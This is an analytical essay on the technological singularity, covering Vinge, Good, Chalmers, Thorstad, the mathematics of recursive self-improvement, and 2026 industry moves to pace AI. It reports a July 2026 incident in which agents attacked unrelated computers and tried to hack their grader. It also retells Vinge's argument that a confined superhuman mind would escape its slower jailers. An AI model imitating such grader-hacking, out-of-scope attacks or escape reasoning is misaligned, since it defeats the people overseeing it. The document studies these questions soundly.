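The runaway in premise 2 is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and Vinge quotes Good's description of it.

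### Four routes to greater intelligence

Vinge names four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

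In a later talk, Vinge (2010) called the range of projects that might lead to a singularity one of the strongest arguments for expecting it. The argument's strength depends on whether the routes can fail separately. If each of four routes has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%, but it is only 30% if they all succeed or fail together. Vinge says that all the routes except biology depend largely on better computer hardware, so the chance in this example would be somewhere in between.

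The routes have also fared differently. Vinge expected intelligence amplification, his term for improving human intelligence with computers, to be much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov organized the first such match in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat any computer playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. No computer network has become superhumanly intelligent. By 2010 Vinge had dropped biology from his list of routes and added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. In practice premise 1 now depends mostly on AI, so the variety of routes supports it less than it seemed to in 1993.

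### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge thought that once a machine matched human intelligence, people would soon build one that surpassed it. The easiest way would be to run the same program on faster hardware. He called the result weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that thinks much faster.

Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only the results that people had checked. Vinge asks readers to imagine being held prisoner by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Three weeks for the jailers would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. Drexler's alternative was to build safety rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous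 version.

Strong superhumanity means a better mind, and speed alone would not produce it. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would reach a human insight. He guesses that strongly superhuman minds would share thoughts far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

Vinge's premises need different kinds of superhumanity, which he doesn't spell out. A fast mind is enough for much of premise 2, at least where thinking is what limits progress, but speed helps less elsewhere. A mind a million times faster than ours would wait 19,000 years of its own time for a cell culture that takes a week to grow. Vinge answers that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can simulate things in their heads, and that machines could do the same at far higher speeds. Simulation works for a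 computer chip, whose behaviour engineers can calculate well, but it works badly in much of biology, where we still lack the facts a simulation would need.

Premise 3 seems to require strong superhumanity, because only a mind with thoughts we cannot have would put the future permanently beyond our understanding. A fast team of human-like scientists might finish centuries of physics in a week, but people could presumably learn the results afterwards, much as students now learn three centuries of physics in a few years.

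### Why acceleration ends either way

Ulam's memoir describes von Neumann talking about the acceleration of technology in general. Vinge remarks that von Neumann seemed to have only normal progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, Vinge expected technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

Vinge cites the molecular biologist Gunther Stent for this alternative. In *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969), Stent argued that progress limits itself, because wealth and security weaken the ambition that produces them and because the sciences gradually exhaust their subjects. Vinge points out that Stent allowed that developing a greater-than-human intelligence would be enough to invalidate his forecast.

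Vinge thought that if machine intelligence proved impossible or far too demanding, the result would look like a golden age and would also be "an end of progress". At a workshop in August 1992, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute so much that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If the second minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design.

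This is an informal version of the idea production equation with φ below 1. Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind Moore's law has risen, which is the kind of strain Vinge had in mind. His date for the levelling-off was roughly right for clock speeds, but they stalled because transistors leaked current, and AI chips have kept improving quickly since then.

Computers have also largely closed the gap that worried the 1992 workshop. The fastest machines of that year performed some tens of billions of operations a second, so the pessimistic estimate for the brain was above 10^20. A hundred thousand of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack perform about 2.5 × 10^20, and the largest data centres hold more chips than that. The comparison favours modern chips, because they reach this speed only with less precise numbers. Still, a lack of raw computing power no longer convincingly explains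 why there are no superhuman machines.

Vinge came to think that software was the more likely obstacle. *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005) describes one future in which hardware settles into an equilibrium and another in which exponential growth lasts at least long enough to create our successors. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) explains how the first might come about. In this scenario, ever larger software projects fail, customers stop wanting more powerful computers that nobody can use, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then ends although no physical barrier is in sight. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined elderly "nerds" in 2040 asking what had become of the singularity. So far demand has risen instead, with AI companies buying so much memory that other customers face a shortage.

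On this account, rapid change driven by humans is temporary, because it either produces minds that take over progress from us or slows down because it fails to produce them. Hagel and colleagues conclude from the same record of exponential growth that upheaval is the new normal, but the record so far fits both views equally well. After a singularity, progress would keep accelerating, perhaps for a long time, but people would no longer be causing it, and advice on how to keep up would be of little use.

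The choice between a singularity and a golden age leaves out some futures. A fixed number of researchers could go on improving technology indefinitely but ever more slowly, so that progress neither runs away nor ends. Vinge also took disasters seriously, and in 2007 he called the singularity only the most likely outcome that was not a catastrophe. If the singularity did not happen, he considered a "Wheel of Time", in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, much more plausible than the golden age.

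### Can we see past a greater intelligence?

In the same talk Vinge said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which makes long-term planning impractical "almost by definition". Three years later he said we had learned nothing more about that world.

Yudkowsky's point about predicting Deep Blue supports at least part of this, because it also applies to inventions. Anyone who could predict an invention in full detail would already have invented it. But the argument applies to human inventors too, so it proves more than Vinge wants. The philosopher Karl Popper used it in the 1950s to show that nobody can predict the course of history, since history depends on knowledge that people do not yet have. Someone in 1900 could not have described the internet, although people of ordinary human intelligence went on to invent it. If unpredictability of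 this kind is enough for a singularity, we have been living through one for centuries. Superhuman inventors would make forecasts fail sooner by fitting more discoveries into each year.

In other cases greater intelligence makes the future easier to predict. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing, and the stronger the opponent, the more certain the loss. Physical limits also apply to every mind. A superhuman engineer would still need at least the energy that Landauer's principle requires to erase a bit, and could not send a signal across the Atlantic faster than light. Even Vinge, after calling the new era unknowable, describes the sharing and merging of its minds in some detail.

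A defender of Vinge can reply that the forecast about the grandmaster works only because the rules of chess fix what both players want. We may not know what a superhuman machine wants, and several such machines with different aims would be as hard to predict as a game between two equal grandmasters. An incident in July 2026 shows why knowing the aim matters. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded them. These agents did not surpass people in every respect, and investigators could understand their behaviour afterwards. People failed to foresee it because they had misjudged what the agents would pursue, not because the agents had thoughts beyond human understanding.

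People also disagree about whether there are thoughts that humans could never understand. Vinge's comparison with a dog suggests that there are, since no amount of patience would teach a dog algebra. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans crossed a threshold that dogs never did, and can in principle understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. Neither view has much evidence, because nobody has yet met a mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's.

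Premise 3 is therefore too strong as Vinge states it. Greater intelligence would make our predictions less detailed, but some models of the future would survive. These are mostly about energy, matter and the speed of light, and we couldn't use them to predict whether people would keep their jobs, their rights or their lives. This uncertainty undermines any plan that assumes human affairs will go on as before, although it doesn't show that they will change beyond recognition.

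### Could anyone stop it?

Vinge is most emphatic about premise 4. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

For three decades nobody could test this, because no one with the power to slow AI down had tried. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. Like Vinge, it attributed the lack of a slowdown to competition, saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government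 to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, which they said did not yet exist.

Some companies then slowed down on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. Its *People must remain in control of the future* later said this pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

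On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his first essay on pacing AI development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their AI companies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wanted time to make models safe rather than a halt, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace.

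President Trump rejected the slowdown almost at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, quotes his reasoning: "whoever wins with AI wins". According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he saw AI chiefly as a contest with China, and Congress was too divided to act without him. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China was also unreceptive and called the plan a "Cold War tactic". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, though his company had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

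The companies have gone somewhat further since October. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation to limit how fast AI improves itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to help build better ones. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, and to let the government halt the development of a model that is too powerful to contain. The newspaper thought such a law more likely after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, but Congress had not passed one when Amodei wrote. Also on 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable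 superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said it was "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

These delays are small. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, or about 20% every six weeks. Outsiders can't check the delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date, and that the company released new models in September and November as usual. The post also gives a reason to believe the delay happened. Anthropic had already listed it as a risk to investors in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

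The year's events strongly support Vinge's account of competitive pressure. Companies that said they were afraid slowed down by weeks, and said competition prevented a longer delay. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His statement is close to what Vinge wrote in 1993, but it is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because a company that wants to keep building AI benefits when people believe that nobody can stop.

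But premise 4 is about what would happen if governments were terrified, and in 2026 the most important government was not. Trump's refusal shows that governments may not want to stop AI, but since no one attempted a ban, it doesn't show that they couldn't.

Vinge also assumes that when one competitor stops, another simply carries on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, methods and research. If the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy and slow down as well. An American slowdown might therefore shrink the lead less than people assume, although a long enough one would still eliminate it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks safety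 would require many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

Nuclear weapons suggest what such an agreement might achieve. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today, largely because the materials are scarce and governments can track them. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, and few companies can make them. But nuclear controls came after the first bombs, and did not stop the countries that already had them from building thousands more. To prove Vinge wrong, a treaty on AI would have to prevent the first superhuman machine from ever being built. Governments seem much more likely to be able to delay a singularity by years than to rule it out, and a delay is consistent with premise 4,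 which gives no date.

Vinge believed that people could still influence how the singularity began, even if it was inevitable. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off.

### Where the date stands

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that for the last thirty years AI enthusiasts had been predicting success within the next thirty. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the forecast in 2010 and died in 2024, six years before the later date.

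As of December 2026, the window has four years left. The event has not happened by Vinge's definition, which requires minds that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Amodei claims only that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain". In a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, he says that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. John Schulman, who signed the employees' statement, considers the leading labs "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Both men work in the industry and might be too optimistic about it, but hardly anyone in a comparable position would have made such claims in 1993.

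Even a correct forecast of the singularity might be hard to recognize if the takeoff is soft. A soft takeoff, as Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* uses the term, takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would leave no such doubt. In *Signs of the Singularity*, a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he imagined an experiment that finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. Gizmodo quotes his two reasons for thinking this possible: the speed at which malicious software spreads, and the rise of humans, who changed things far faster than other animals could. His example of malicious software was the Slammer worm, which infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in 2003. The worm only copied itself, however, so it shows how quickly a finished program can spread, not how quickly a machine could improve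 itself. The rise of humans is a closer parallel, but it took many thousands of years.

Vinge's prediction could still come true by 2030, the end of his window, and the hardware he thought necessary probably exists. AI would have to overtake people by then in everything where people are still ahead, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would use up as much as half of the time left.

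## The intelligence explosion

Vinge's break depends on machines that design better machines. He took the idea from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), Good claimed that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

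He called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* quotes. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a collection of passages from the paper. He got the date wrong, but he correctly guessed that machine intelligence would need a huge number of parallel calculations, which is how AI chips work.

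Good's argument proves less than he claimed. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are. It can then build a successor better than anything people could have built, and therefore better than itself. The successor is an even better designer, so the machines keep improving. But the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Good's premises allow each improvement to be smaller and slower than the last, which would hardly be an explosion.

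### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

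The first premise is supposed to come true within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each one holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of money or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be almost trivially true.

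Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Critics can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or that the brain depends on something no machine can copy. Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour alone, which avoids the objection that a machine might lack consciousness.

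In 2010 David Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Progress has been faster than that forecast suggests. Today's models program and do mathematics far better than an average person, but they still fail at some things most people find easy. Whether they already count as human-level AI, as his first premise requires, depends on how one weighs different abilities.

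Getting from human-level AI to something better requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to get geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Engineers can extend machine learning, however, by improving the learning algorithm or training the system for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. The main reservation is cost, because companies have extended the method largely by buying far more computation.

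### The proportionality thesis

The step from superhuman AI to vastly superhuman AI depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

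If the thesis fails, even infinitely many improvements may produce only a small total gain. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying the whole infinite series gives a final intelligence only 21% above the starting point.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He points out that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad makes two good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The first is that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing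 computers. The example is about design ability and doesn't connect it to intelligence in general.

Chalmers can accept part of this, because he also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs only an ability that improves itself, such as the ability to program AI systems, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. He admits the link may be weak, since a machine that gets better at programming might not get better at making peace, and he doubts that happiness would rise with design ability. An explosion in AI research could therefore leave much of life unchanged.

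### How quickly the generations arrive

Each generation of AI could be more intelligent than the last without arriving any sooner, so the claim that the generations come faster needs a separate argument. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave one in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of designing them. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Yudkowsky popularized the argument in 1996 but later withdrew his support for it.

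If the first generation takes T years and each later one takes a fraction q as long as the one before, the total is T + qT + q²T + …, which equals T/(1 − q) when q is below 1. Infinitely many generations then take twice as long as the first if q is 50%, and ten times as long if q is 90%. If q is 100% or more, the sum grows without limit, so there is no finite date by which all the generations are complete. The table assumes a first generation of two years and also shows how long 49 generations take, which is enough for a hundredfold gain if each generation improves on the last by 10%.

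| Each generation takes | Infinitely many generations | 49 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% as long as the last | 4 years | 4 years |
| 90% as long | 20 years | just under 20 years |
| 100% as long | no finite date | 98 years |
| 110% as long | no finite date | about 2,100 years |

The infinite cases are impossible in practice. If each generation took half as long as the last, the machines would have to design, build and test the 27th in less than a second. If no generation can take less than three months, because factories and training runs take time, the 49 generations take 15 years instead of four. A limit like this rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but a hundredfold rise in intelligence within 15 years would still be a break in human affairs.

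### When machines do the research

The idea production equation, dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ, makes the condition for a runaway more precise. As long as people do the research, research effort S depends on how many of them there are. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it, and that the amount they can do is proportional to the level of technology A, so that S = kA. This would happen if A measured the efficiency of AI software, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting kA for S gives:

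dA/dt = δ · k^λ · A^(λ+φ)

This is Sandberg's growth equation with λ + φ as the exponent. If the sum is above 1, the level of technology becomes infinite in finite time. If it is 1, technology grows exponentially, and if it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the last.

| λ | φ | λ + φ | Each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
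| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 107% as long as the last | Growth slows |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | Exponential growth |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 93% | Infinite after about 15 times the first doubling |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 71% | Infinite after about 3.4 times the first doubling |

Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the outcome from a slowdown to runaway acceleration. Published estimates of λ differ by much more than 0.2, so we can't use them to determine which outcome to expect.

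When φ is below 1, the condition is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) being above 1. This ratio, the return to research, is easier to measure because it equals the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, it is about a third for the American economy as a whole. If the same ratio applied to AI software, full automation would produce a burst of progress that soon faded.

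### Bottlenecks

An AI laboratory needs computers to test its researchers' ideas, and better software doesn't give it more computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and for training that didn't feed directly into a released model.

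Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, which would normally lead to runaway growth. Now let research effort equal R^0.4 × E^0.6, where R is the number of AI researchers and E is the computation available for experiments. If E stays fixed while R grows with A, the exponent on A is only 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and growth slows down. If researchers can't replace experiments at all, extra researchers beyond a certain number add nothing to research effort.

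Nobody knows how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but their results were inconclusive. AI systems doing research might also choose experiments better than people do and so waste fewer.

Improvement can also be uneven. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total computation falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training is only about twice as efficient, and improving the same process further adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It seems likely wherever AI improves most at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and least at choosing which new designs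 to try. Some of the easily checked tasks also have little room left for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, even a superhuman programmer can only double its speed.

A shortage of good training data could also hold AI back, though Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data. People are another bottleneck. The Decoder reports that at Anthropic, whose models write most of its code, the time people need to review it has become the limit.

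Money can ease several of these bottlenecks. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investors, and companies spend the proceeds on chips and data. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computation has doubled every seven months since 2022. An acceleration that depends on such spending would be slower than one in software alone, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres first.

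### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad grants that AI may reach human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad begins by arguing that supporters of the singularity hypothesis need extraordinary evidence, because it is an extraordinary claim that sustained, accelerating growth will produce an intelligence several orders of magnitude above ours. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for instance, includes a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad is right to be sceptical of a forecast like this, but a much smaller change could still matter a great deal. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could, in a short time, change what AI can do by enough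 to affect safety.

His next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

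The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is sound, but it doesn't rule out a runaway. One is still possible if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that chip research rose eighteenfold, but chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research. The return to research was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for a runaway. If chip research had grown in proportion to chip density, progress would have accelerated even as each researcher became less productive.

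Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to stop an explosion. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest can't change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but a tenfold acceleration would still fit a decade of AI research into a year. His fourth reason, physical limits, has a similar weakness. Such limits exist, but software could improve a great deal before reaching any known limit, and Thorstad's examples, overheating circuits and transistors a few atoms across, concern chips rather than software.

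Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, researchers found that exponential increases in computation produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips now have about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

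This objection depends on the units. Chess ratings, for example, use a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed that his own argument has the same problem. If it works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. One candidate appeared in 2025, when the research organization METR began to measure the length of tasks that AI can complete and found that it was growing exponentially. But a scale chosen for convenience can't show how much better AI has become at improving AI, which is the only thing that determines whether there will be an explosion.

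Thorstad shows that Good was wrong to call an intelligence explosion unquestionable and that the proportionality thesis isn't obvious, but he doesn't show that the thesis is false. His examples of diminishing returns come mostly from fields where the number of human researchers couldn't grow along with their discoveries, whereas the dispute is about what happens when the number of researchers can.

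### Estimates of the return to software research

The most detailed estimate of that return comes from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research group Forethought. They started from Epoch AI's estimate that the efficiency of computer-vision software had doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. They raised this figure because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and lowered it because earlier researchers had a growing supply of computation for their experiments and because progress should get harder near the limits of software. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

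The central estimate implies that progress would keep accelerating, but the range includes values at which it would soon slow down. Epoch AI's own results also fall on both sides of 1, with an estimate of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Such estimates are weak evidence for either outcome, partly because they assume that the past effect of adding human researchers predicts the effect of adding AI researchers. Nobody can yet check how large the adjustments for experiments and capability should be.

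Cunningham and eight other economists use a simpler calculation. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and they assume that research effort has tripled too, which gives a return of exactly 1. But this return determines the outcome only if AI does all the research. At present AI speeds up people's work to some extent, so they also estimate how much research effort rises when AI improves.

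Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration in AI could be self-sustaining, meaning that capabilities would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stopped growing. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. The index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. If algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to research effort (a return of 1), the acceleration sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also make research effort about 2.7 times as large, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

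Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9% per point, each improvement in algorithms supplies roughly 60% of the extra research effort needed for the process to sustain itself. In the same model, once this feedback had fully built up, software would improve about 2.4 times as fast as it would from growth in people and computers alone.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumptions. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. If their efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18% per point. If it grew tenfold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the threshold would be about 7%, and today's 9% would already exceed it. The error could also go the other way, because research effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding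 models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also warn that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which has clearly begun, while others mean only AI that improves itself with no human help.

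### How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI companies report rapid change on several measures. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, its own rating of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code Anthropic's engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Willison (2026) guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

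These figures mostly measure how much the companies use AI, and usage can grow much faster than research does. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, especially if AI writes longer programs or people accept code they would once have thought unnecessary. Anthropic doesn't claim that its research has accelerated that much, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model released in September, reports no sustained twofold acceleration.

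Arithmetic shows how both of Anthropic's findings could be true. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to take over half the work, and for a tenfold gain it would need to take over 90%. This calculation is simplified, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and work it leads still takes time. But it shows why automation can advance a long way before research speeds up much, and why the last few tasks that need people have such a large effect on the overall speed.

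Employees' own estimates are higher. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of around fourfold in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates may be unreliable. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI is much better now, so the slowdown has probably disappeared, but people may still misjudge their own speed. If the survey answers are too high, then the figure of 9% per point that Cunningham and colleagues derived from such reports is also too high.

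AI went from reproducing the results of about 20% of the published papers in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. But as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, public tests don't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and only evidence from inside AI companies can. The companies therefore control most of the evidence about a process they expect to profit from. Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to publish more of it, including how much they spend running AI for research and how quickly their algorithms improve. A controlled experiment that gave some teams a better model than others would be more informative than any survey.

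Even good measurements at one company could miss the start of self-amplifying AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI development with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, because the growth rate is still low when it starts to rise. Progress can also be very fast without amplifying itself, for instance when companies spend more. If AI companies share or copy one another's improvements, the industry as a whole can become self-amplifying even though no single company is.

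## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In Good's and Vinge's accounts, progress starts to feed on itself once machines can design better machines. Ray Kurzweil thinks it has done so since life began. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out an argument with five premises:

1. Evolution uses its own results. Each stage produces more capable methods, which help to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially.
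2. Technology continues biological evolution at a higher speed, because people keep a record of each stage and build on it.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
4. Any single method of solving a problem, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually runs out. A new paradigm then takes over in time for growth to continue.
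5. The resources behind this growth are "relatively unbounded".

Kurzweil concludes that technology grows double exponentially and will bring about a singularity this century. His main example is computing. He points out that Moore's law was the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

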